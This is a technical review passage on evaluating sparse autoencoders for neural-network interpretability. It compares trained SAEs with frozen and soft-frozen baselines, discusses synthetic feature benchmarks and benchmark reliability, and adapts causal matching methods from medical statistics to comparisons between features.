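The table gives the results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds.

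| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline matches them in all three. The probing figure comes from a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder, and the causal editing figure comes from one with a soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88 in interpretability. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the average was at most about 0.79.

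The causal editing scores also understate the gap between frozen and trained SAEs, because an edit that changes nothing gets 0.5, the average of 0 for intended changes and 1 for leaving other facts alone. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but still got 0.485. The other frozen decoders and encoders on Llama scored between 0.48 and 0.50, and the trained SAEs only about 0.53. The near-tie on Llama mostly reflects how little any of these SAEs could edit.

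At layer 12 of Gemma, where editing works, the frozen decoder in the table scores 0.05 above 0.5 and the trained SAE scores 0.22 above it. For BatchTopK SAEs with at least 160 active latents, Korznikov and colleagues report 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder and 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. By those figures, the frozen decoder's margin above 0.5 is between a third and a half of the trained SAE's.

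Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a baseline on each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for single-latent probing and 20 for causal editing. The ten causal editing comparisons without a significant difference include all six with the soft-frozen decoder. The other four come from a Gemma layer where even the trained SAE scored only 0.51.

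Three seeds are too few to show that two SAEs are equally good. In the BatchTopK comparison behind the abstract's probing figures, the trained SAE leads the frozen-decoder SAE by 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. The frozen-decoder SAE might be as good as the trained one, or it might lose over a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

### Why the soft-frozen decoder is a weak null

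The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it can also learn the most. Shi and colleagues cite it in their survey of superposition as evidence that high scores can arise with directions that "barely move from their random initialization". But a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which is a lot of movement in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Suppose a latent starts at a random unit vector s, and the network has a feature along a unit vector t perpendicular to s. Training can move the latent to

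w = 0.8s + 0.6t.

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with s, so it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/48, or 0.02, so the latent's cosine with the feature is about 29 times what chance would typically give. The best of the 73,728 starting directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, and training could raise it to 0.67 within the constraint.

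Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot find features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a good argument that no latent will point exactly along the feature, but a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it could still be useful for editing. Adding one unit of that latent moves the activation 0.6 units along the feature and 0.8 units in a random direction, and isotropic random pushes usually have relatively little effect on a model's output.

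They also tightened the constraint, which shows how much the movement matters. The next table covers BatchTopK SAEs at the same layer, all with isotropic starting directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
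| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues find that probing and editing scores hold up well between 0.80 and 0.95, and conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has learned features. In the last row, though, letting the directions move by just 18 degrees closes about three quarters of the causal-editing gap between a frozen and a fully trained decoder, which suggests that the learned part of the direction matters a great deal for editing. Single-latent probing shows no such pattern, as expected for a score that depends on the encoder.

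They had chosen 0.8 because ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions early in training, which they call lazy training. After 10% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and its decoder directions had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values. If ordinary SAEs do most of their learning within the permitted range, the soft-frozen constraint restricts training very little, and we should expect soft-frozen SAEs to perform about as well as fully trained ones.

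The conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has become more cautious. The February 2026 version concluded that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing says instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and the November revision adds that the findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments support this later conclusion better, since a baseline may score well because the metric is too easy or because the baseline has also learned something.

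The revision also recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines alongside it, with several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately. This would prevent a reader from combining one baseline's best score with another's.

### Planted features and the power of a test

When a trained SAE and a baseline get similar scores, either training added little or the test failed to detect what it added. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, and measuring it requires cases where the effect is known to exist. Researchers can create such cases by choosing feature directions and generating artificial activations from them. They can then check whether an SAE trained on those activations recovers the directions.

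Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. Three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features fired equally often. That last result shows that an SAE can recover nearly all 3,200 features from 100 dimensions under the study's recovery criterion. It also suggests that uneven frequencies are a large part of the difficulty. Missing a rare feature reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so training does little to make the SAE learn that feature.

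The February abstract said that SAEs recover 9% of the features, while the later one limits the claim to three of the four designs. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage, and its frozen versions were competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded on the artificial data only because that data was simple, with features that fire independently. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks they used on real activations can't detect better recovery.

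Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic set of planted features, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. To generate an activation, the program first randomly selects which features fire, with some correlation between them. It then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. Finally, the program multiplies each active feature's direction by a random strength and adds the results. About 34 features are active at a time, and the most common fires hundreds of times as often as the rarest.

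Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and treated each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to its decoder direction. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, where 1 means that the latent fires exactly when the feature does. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a simple linear detector could recover information that the SAEs missed. Having fewer latents than features makes an SAE more likely to mix several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem to solve, since SAEs for language models probably have too few latents as well.

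Here too, better reconstruction did not imply better feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, explained the most variance but recovered features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance and recovered the features less well.

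Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again came closest to the planted directions, with an average best cosine of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on the number of active latents. Matryoshka came last, at 0.31 and 0.38, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first. The two groups used different training settings and similarity measures, so it is unclear which design recovers features best. Both groups found that an autoencoder can explain a large share of the variance and still recover features poorly.

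Planted features can mislead in the other direction, by making an SAE design look better than it is. They are linear by construction, and their number and correlations have to be chosen without knowing the true values for a real language model. A design that fails on planted features is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

### An audit of SAE benchmarks

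Planted features can also show whether a benchmark correctly identifies a good SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of such benchmarks, which includes the probing and editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. SAEBench also includes two tests based on ablating latents. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are ablated. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the latents for one class lowers the accuracy of only that class's probe.

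To measure noise, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same Gemma SAE, changing only the random seed. Two single runs must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five scores to be significantly different at the 5% level. To measure validity, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and correlated their benchmark scores with how closely their decoder directions matched the planted ones.

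| Benchmark | Smallest reliable difference between two runs | Rank correlation with recovery of planted directions |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 | Not testable |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.004 | Not testable |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.039 | 0.60 |

The probing gap between trained and frozen decoders is 0.03, but reseeding the benchmark alone can produce a gap of 0.035 between single runs. Probing scores can also saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single planted features, although the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A tie at that level would therefore be very little help in judging which SAE was better.

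SCR failed a more basic check, in which Chanin built a perfect SAE with the planted directions as its decoder directions and exactly the right latent strengths. At the standard setting of 10 ablated latents, this SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP scores both fell as real SAEs trained for longer, so a nearly untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one.

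TPP's correlation of 0.60 is weaker evidence for the metric than it appears. An SAE with 4,096 latents should mostly track the 4,096 most common features, so Chanin used tasks about rarer features as a negative control. TPP's correlation with recovery was even higher on those tasks, at 0.71. On the common features, the correlation was close to zero at the standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP. The most reliable benchmark in the audit was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

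The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training on interpretability and RAVEL. Planted activations can't be used to check this near-parity, because interpretability needs natural language and RAVEL needs a real language model. On SynthSAEBench, geometry suggests that a soft-frozen SAE's latents could have cosines of 0.6 or more with the planted directions, which is within the range of Chanin's fully trained SAEs. The baseline would then recover planted features about as well as some trained SAEs, so it would have the property that the comparison is meant to test.

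### Ablations carried across training seeds

A frozen decoder is a more convincing control in a test that depends on the decoder directions. Li (2026) asked in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* whether a latent belongs to the network or only to one training run of the SAE. SAEs trained from different seeds often learn different directions, and *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports cases in which their similarity stayed within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries.

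Li trained five SAEs at each of three settings of the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired latents across SAEs so that their decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated a latent in one SAE and, separately, its partner in another. If δ is the change in the model's output from the original ablation and δ′ the change from its partner's, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

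summed over 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, a limit that Li fixed before measuring the three settings.

| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Active latents per token, trained / frozen decoder | Unexplained variance, trained / frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 552 / 1,177 | 0.105 / 0.185 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 223 / 929 | 0.096 / 0.140 |
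| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 76 / 389 | 0.045 / 0.107 |

When Li paired trained latents with latents from frozen-decoder SAEs, none of 3,200 pairs passed the test in any setting. Li also checked the test on altered copies of each SAE where the right answer was clear. Reordering and rescaling the latents without changing their contributions should preserve the match, and all 640 such pairs passed. Giving each decoder direction another latent's encoder should break the match, and all 640 such pairs failed, even though their decoder directions were identical.

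The zero for frozen decoders is less informative than it seems, because geometry almost guarantees it. Consider the same error at the layer where the ablation takes place. Let c be the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the latents' activity across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall activity. The error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

which is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². To get down to 0.25, the pair needs cρ to be at least 0.87. The best of 6,144 random directions in these models' 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given latent, so its error is at least 0.98. The later layers could change this, but in Li's experiments the error at the edited layer predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of matched pairs.

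By the same calculation, a soft-frozen decoder could reach a cosine of about 0.7 with a given trained latent, which gives an error of at least 0.5. It would probably fail Li's test too, even though it nearly matches full training on causal editing. Testing it would show whether Li's test distinguishes full training from partial learning, which the frozen decoder cannot show.

Li's other controls had trained decoders. Li trained one set of SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, and only 1 of 5,120 pairs with these SAEs passed. Another control, which Li added after seeing the main results, kept the trained SAEs but gave each latent another latent's partner. None of the 4,608 pairs passed. This control is also easy to beat, because two latents chosen at random rarely have similar directions. Pairing each latent with its second-closest counterpart would make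 a control that is harder to beat.

The 12% to 70% that pass are good evidence that some latents' effects do not depend on the SAE's seed, but they do not show what those latents represent. Li tried to name the latents using labeled objects in the images, but more than 90% did not match any object category well enough to be named.

Besides having different directions, the frozen-decoder SAEs used two to five times as many active latents per token as the trained ones and still explained less of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with the same number of active latents, but then the frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the trained one 85%. Random directions describe activations less efficiently than learned ones, so matching the SAEs on one of these two properties widens the gap in the other.

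## Matching theory applied to features

Because Li's frozen-decoder and trained SAEs differed in more than their directions, a gap between them could have more than one cause. The same problem arises when researchers compare single features. A sentiment latent may fire more strongly than the latents chosen as its controls, and this alone could explain why ablating it does more damage. Medical researchers face a similar problem when comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not. Statisticians have developed methods for finding comparable patients, which interpretability researchers can adapt to find comparable features.

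### A medical example

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 300 | 50% | 100 | 40% |
| Mild cases | 100 | 90% | 500 | 80% |
| All | 400 | 60% | 600 | 73% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points in both severe and mild cases. Yet the overall recovery rate was 13 points lower among patients who took it, because most of them were severely ill. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

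In the standard notation, patient i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the drug and Yᵢ(0) without it. The drug's effect on that patient is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. To find the average effect on the patients who took the drug, a researcher has to estimate their outcomes without it from other patients. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) states two conditions that make this possible. Let T be 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the rest, and let X be the measured covariates.

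- **Ignorability:** (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | X. Among patients with the same covariates, who took the drug is unrelated to how they would do with or without it. This fails if doctors also considered something that nobody recorded, such as frailty.
- **Overlap:** 0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1. At every value of the covariates, some patients take the drug and some do not. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, gives an example where this fails. If all adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, nobody can separate the effect of the drugs from the effect of the drinking.

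If both conditions hold, the researcher can compare each treated patient with untreated patients of the same severity. Without the drug, 40% of the 300 severe cases and 80% of the 100 mild cases would have recovered, or 50% overall. The actual rate was 60%, so the comparison gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points.

Two further assumptions are together called the stable unit-treatment value assumption (SUTVA). One patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome, and there must be only one version of the treatment.

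### The effect of an edit and the effect of content

For features, the units are latents or directions instead of patients. The "treatment" is having the claimed content, so if the claim is about sentiment, T is 1 for a sentiment latent and 0 for a latent about something else. The outcome is a score or an effect, such as the accuracy a model loses when a researcher ablates the latent.

Measuring what ablating a particular latent does to the output needs no matching, because a researcher can run the network on the same prompt with and without the ablation. The researcher then observes both potential outcomes, which is impossible with patients. The average difference over many prompts of one kind is the average effect of the ablation on prompts of that kind.

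The researcher does need to make the intended edit and nothing else. If an SAE rebuilds an activation h as b + Dz, where z lists the strengths of the latents, it leaves an error e = h − (b + Dz). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends keeping this error when changing z to z′:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

Replacing h with b + Dz′ would also delete the error, and the measured effect would then include the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

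Each measurement of ablation damage comes from a controlled experiment, but to conclude that the damage occurred because the latent is about sentiment requires an observational comparison between latents. Experimenters do not assign a latent's content. Training produces it together with the latent's firing frequency, strength and all its other properties.

Suppose fifty hospitals each run a randomized trial of the same operation, and the operation works better in teaching hospitals. Even if every trial is sound, nobody randomized which hospitals teach, so the operation might work better there because the patients are younger.

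Suppose that ablating any latent does 0.2 units of damage per unit of average activation, whatever the latent is about. If the sentiment latents have an average activation of 5 and the controls an average of 2, the damage is 1.0 for the sentiment latents and 0.4 for the controls. The gap of 0.6 comes entirely from the difference in activation, so it would disappear if the controls also had an average activation of 5. If ablating the sentiment latents did an extra 0.3 units of damage because of their content, the gap would be 0.9 with the original controls and the correct 0.3 with the matched ones.

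Observational scores can't replace the ablation either. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) study the practice of choosing which latents to edit by how they vary with a behavior across natural prompts. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that one such method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish" in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large as the first.

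They picked this example after the main analysis, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. For each pair, they predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the correct answer's probability. Predictions based on the model's gradient were right in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Predictions from a linear probe fitted across prompts were right in 17% to 35%.

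Guo and colleagues also prove that this is a limit of the data and not just a flaw in the probe. Natural prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which their activations differ. Two networks could agree on all those prompts and still respond in opposite ways to an edit that moves the activation in another direction.

### Which covariates to match on

The rule in medicine is to match on any variable that may affect both the treatment and the outcome. Stuart advises including covariates generously, because leaving out a confounder usually does more harm than including an irrelevant variable. The exception is a variable that the treatment may have affected.

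In a drug study, covariates measured before treatment cannot be consequences of it. Training produces a feature's content and its covariates together, so researchers cannot use timing to rule out that a covariate is a consequence of the content. They have to argue for each covariate's role, which can depend on the claim.

| Covariate | Usual role | When the role differs |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | Nuisance | Part of the effect, if the claim is about the total damage over a body of text |
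| Activation size | Nuisance, because ablating a more active latent removes more | Part of the content, if the latent fires more strongly on "superb" than on "good" |
| Decoder norm | Nuisance | Irrelevant, if every decoder direction has length 1 |
| Layer | Nuisance | Part of the claim, if it concerns where the network represents sentiment |
| Token specificity | Part of the content, if the claim is that the latent is abstract | Nuisance, if the claim concerns only the topic |
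| Alignment with the output vocabulary | Consequence of the content | Nuisance, if the claim is that later layers process the feature further |

A latent's content partly determines how often it fires. A latent for the word "the" fires often because the word is common, and no latent for a rare chemical could fire as often. Matching on frequency is still reasonable for the claim that sentiment latents matter more on the tokens where they fire, but it leaves out any effect that content has by making a latent fire more often. It also fails without overlap, when the groups being compared have no latents with similar frequencies, as with "the" and the chemical.

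*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it, and found that reliability was lower in wider SAEs. The decline remained after the latents were reweighted so that SAEs of different widths had similar frequency distributions, so differences in frequency did not explain it.

The relevant quantity is the product of a latent's activation size and its decoder norm, because halving the activations and doubling the length of the decoder direction leaves the latent's contribution to the network unchanged. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physical equations, matched controls on average activation and ignored decoder norm because all its decoder directions had length 1.

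Token specificity (low entropy over tokens, in Heap and colleagues' measure) can be the treatment itself. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares latents that respond to a single token with other latents of similar activation size. Matching the two groups on token specificity as well would make the comparison impossible.

Alignment with the output vocabulary measures how strongly a latent's decoder direction directly raises the scores of particular next words. A latent for praise might raise the scores of "great" and "wonderful". This is one way the latent's content can affect the output, so matching controls on alignment would hide part of the effect.

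Matching controls only for measured covariates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for instance, cautions that its frequency-matched comparison does not rule out differences in content type.

### Why matching on a consequence goes wrong

Suppose damage equals 0.2 times activation plus 0.5 times alignment with the output vocabulary. Sentiment latents and controls both have an average activation of 5, but content gives the sentiment latents an alignment of 3, compared with 1 for the controls. The damage is 2.5 for the sentiment latents and 1.5 for the controls, so content causes a gap of 1.0. If the researcher also matches on alignment, the new controls have an alignment of 3 and the gap disappears. The researcher might conclude that content has no effect, when all of its effect passes through alignment.

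Matching on a consequence can also create a spurious difference. Suppose a sentiment latent changes the output by 3 units, 2 from its content and 1 from general disruption of the text. An ordinary control causes the same 1 unit of disruption. If the researcher accepts only controls that change the output by 3 units, a control without relevant content must cause 3 units of disruption to qualify. The sentiment latent would then seem to harm fluency unusually little, only because the researcher had picked unusually disruptive controls.

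Matching controls on the size of their effect on the output can still suit a narrower claim. *PhysSAE* used a second set of controls that changed the network's output by a similar overall amount but were not aligned with the physical concept under study. These controls show whether a concept latent's effect is more concentrated in the expected region than the effect of an equally influential latent. They could not test whether the concept's latents have a larger effect on the output, because the matching makes the sizes similar.

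It can also be unclear whether a covariate is a consequence. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) compared removing the alpha rhythm, a prominent brain wave, from EEG recordings with a sham edit. Removing alpha changed the firing frequencies of an SAE's latents 7.33 times as much as the sham edit on average, but only 1.42 times as much when both edits distorted the signal equally. The paper warns against reading this drop as the share of the effect caused by distortion. Removing alpha distorts the signal so much partly because the alpha rhythm is strong.

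### How to match

Stuart divides matching into four steps, which for latents would be as follows:

1. Measure the covariates of every candidate latent on the same text, and define the distance between two latents.
2. Choose controls close to each target.
3. Check whether the covariates of the two groups are now similar, and return to the first two steps if they are not.
4. Compare the outcomes.

The first three steps must not use the outcomes. Otherwise a researcher could keep changing the controls until the result looked right. This is easy to arrange with latents, because measuring firing frequencies takes much less compute than ablating every latent. The researcher can choose the controls first and ablate only those.

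A simpler alternative is to fit a line to damage against activation and subtract its predictions. But where the groups do not overlap, the result depends on the assumed shape of the relationship. Suppose damage is 0.04 times the square of activation, and content has no effect. Controls with activations of 1 and 3 have damage of 0.04 and 0.36, and a line through these points predicts 0.68 at an activation of 5. Targets with that activation have damage of 1.0, so this method wrongly attributes 0.32 units of damage to content. Matching would reveal the problem, since no control has an activation close to 5.

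**Exact matching** uses only controls with identical covariates. It works for matching on layer, which has few values, but rarely for matching on several covariates at once. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated people and 523 controls and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categories.

**Coarsened exact matching** divides each covariate into bins and matches targets with controls that fall in the same bin on every covariate. If 6 targets and 30 controls share the same bins, each control can be given one fifth the weight of a target, so that both groups have the same total weight. The researcher then analyzes the matched latents using the unbinned values.

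Latents in the same bin can still differ. If one bin covers activations from 2 to 6, its targets might average 4.5 and its controls 3.0. In the example with 0.2 units of damage per unit of activation, that leaves a false gap of 0.3 units of damage. Wan (2026) argues in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* that such leftover confounding makes the result depend on a correct model of the outcome. Finer bins reduce this problem, but the number of cells quickly becomes unmanageable. For 65,536 latents, a common software default would use 17 bins per covariate, so five covariates would give about 1.4 million cells, most of them empty.

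**Mahalanobis matching** uses a distance that accounts for the scale and correlation of the covariates:

D = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the covariates of two latents. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates across latents, not of the activations. Suppose log frequency and activation size have a correlation of 0.8. If a control is one standard deviation higher than the target on both, D is 1.1. If it is one standard deviation higher on one and lower on the other, D is 10, because that combination is much rarer. According to Stuart, the method works quite well with fewer than about eight covariates, but less well with many covariates or when their distributions are far from normal.

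**Propensity-score matching** reduces all the covariates to one number, e(x) = P(T = 1 | x). For latents, this is the probability that a latent with covariates x is a target. Researchers usually estimate it with a logistic regression,

log[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] = α + βᵀx,

and match latents with similar values of the left side, called the logit.

Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that, among units with the same true propensity score e(x), the covariates x have the same distribution for treated and untreated units. Once e(x) is known, x gives no further information about the chance of being a target, so x and T are independent given e(x).

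Suppose 60 latents have a score of 0.25, and 40 of them fire often but weakly while 20 fire rarely but strongly. On average, a quarter of each kind are targets, which gives 10 frequent and 5 rare targets, and 30 frequent and 15 rare controls. Two thirds of the targets and two thirds of the controls fire often, so the two groups are balanced. But individual pairs may not be, since a target that fires often can easily be paired with a control that fires rarely.

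A **caliper** sets the largest distance allowed between a target and its control. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* gives a rule of thumb of 0.2 standard deviations of the logit, although the best width depends on the balance it achieves. If the logit has a standard deviation of 1.5, the caliper is 0.3, and a target with a score of 0.20 can be matched to a control with a score between about 0.16 and 0.25. A wider caliper leaves more confounding, while a narrower one leaves more targets without a control. Dropping those targets limits the claim to targets that have comparable controls.

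The researcher also has to decide whether several targets may share a control. In the medical example, 300 severe cases took the drug but only 100 did not. If each untreated patient can be used only once and there is no caliper, 200 severe cases are matched to mild ones. Then 70% of the controls recover, and the drug seems to lower the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. Sharing controls avoids this, but the result depends heavily on the few controls that are used many times.

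Small details of the procedure can also affect the outcome of matching. Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, warn that matching in random order can give quite different results from the same data, so an analyst could pick a convenient one. In an earlier version of *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026), the matching program silently discarded treated units when their closest controls were already taken. Fixing this sharply increased the share of units that propensity-score matching kept.

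Weighting instead keeps all the controls but counts some more than others, so that the covariate averages agree. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (Kaul and Kim, 2025) points out that very tight agreement can push some weights close to zero, so fewer units contribute to the estimate.

### The dispute over propensity scores

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, object to propensity-score matching because of mismatched pairs like those above. They compare matching methods to two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomized experiment, treatment is assigned by coin flip, so the groups may differ by chance. In a blocked experiment, the researcher pairs units with identical covariates and then randomizes within each pair, so the groups cannot differ on those covariates. Propensity-score matching can approximate only a completely randomized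 experiment, while Mahalanobis and coarsened exact matching can approximate a blocked one.

King and Nielsen also argue that tightening the caliper eventually makes balance worse. Once the scores are nearly equal, they can't be used to identify badly matched pairs, so removing more pairs is like removing them at random. Suppose a man and a woman received a treatment, and another man and woman did not. The groups are perfectly balanced. If we randomly remove one person from each group, there is a 50% chance that the two people left are a man and a woman, who don't match. King and Nielsen call this effect the propensity-score paradox.

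In a simulation, they created 100 datasets with a true effect of 2 and fitted 512 plausible regression models to each. As the caliper narrowed, the estimates from different models first grew closer together and then spread apart. The largest of the 512 estimates also fell and then rose, so a researcher who favored large effects could report a more biased result. With Mahalanobis matching, the spread and the largest estimate both kept shrinking. They report similar patterns in two published studies and in almost all of more than 20 unpublished datasets.

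Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the leftover imbalance is due to chance. Some controls fire more often than their targets and others less often, and the differences tend to cancel over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure of imbalance averages distances, which are never negative, so it cannot show this canceling. Wan adds that the bias in the simulation comes from picking the largest of many estimates, and that there is no reason to narrow a caliper once the groups are balanced.

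*On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) also objects that King and Nielsen's recommendation would not solve the shortage of controls in the medical example. The propensity score is the coarsest summary that still balances the covariates, so matching on the covariates themselves is more demanding and would worsen the shortage.

Simulations by other researchers do not support abandoning propensity-score matching. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* reports three scenarios with adequate overlap, in which propensity-score matching gave the best compromise between balance and the number of units kept of any matching method. No method worked in a fourth scenario, where overlap failed. In Wan's 2026 simulations, propensity-score matching balanced the group averages better than coarsened exact matching.

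Both sides make valid points that apply to features. Chance differences cancel on average, but a researcher with 30 targets has only one set of pairs. With 30 pairs, chance alone would typically make a covariate's average differ between the groups by about 0.26 standard deviations. If activation has a standard deviation of 2, this is about 0.5 units of activation, or 0.1 units of damage in the earlier example. With 1,000 pairs, it would be about 0.02 units of damage. King and Nielsen's concern is therefore more serious when comparing a handful of sentiment latents than when comparing thousands of latents.

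SAE studies often have only a few covariates and tens of thousands of possible controls, which suits Mahalanobis matching. One could also combine the methods by matching exactly on layer, allowing only controls within a propensity-score caliper, and choosing among them by Mahalanobis distance on activation size and frequency.

### Where the analogy strains

Unlike patients in a matched study, latents can overlap in the information they carry. If two latents carry sentiment redundantly, like units A and B in the example from Méloux and colleagues, ablating either one alone changes nothing. A matched comparison of single latents would then find no effect of content, however good the controls were. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the latents behind a chatbot's personas, avoided ablation partly for this reason. It notes that a model can also recover the information from another token.

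A sentiment latent's effect depends on which other latents have the same content, which violates the assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Researchers can reduce the problem by ablating a group of related latents as one unit. The controls then have to be groups as well, and they have to exclude latents close to the targets, because a control that carries some of the same sentiment would make the effect look too small.

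The units in a matched comparison depend on how the SAE was trained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 from five random seeds and compared their 50 most important latents. On average, two SAEs shared 6.4% of these latents. With a penalty on large activations added to the training objective, they shared 94.9%, although reconstruction quality changed by less than 1%. Repeating a matched comparison with another seed could therefore involve largely different units. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency across training runs.

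The number of units can also be ambiguous. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares SAEs by a method that lets one latent correspond to several in another SAE. If a latent for praise splits into one for films and one for food, each fires less often than the original, and ablating each probably does less damage. The split therefore changes a covariate (firing frequency) and probably the outcome (ablation damage), although the network is the same.

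"Having the claimed content" also covers more than one treatment. One sentiment latent might fire on the word "terrible", another on sarcasm, and a third on the overall tone of a review, so an average over the three may not describe any of them.

The most basic difficulty is that a feature may have no well-defined version without its content. A patient who took a drug could have gone without it, but a sentiment latent could not obviously lose its content and stay otherwise the same. Changing its direction would change its overlap with other latents, and changing when it fires would change its frequency. Y(0) therefore has no clear meaning, because it is unclear which altered latent would count as the same unit without its content.

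A matched comparison can still be useful without this counterfactual. Stuart notes that researchers also use matching for noncausal questions, such as studying racial disparities. In a noncausal reading, a gap means that sentiment latents do more damage than other latents with similar measured properties.

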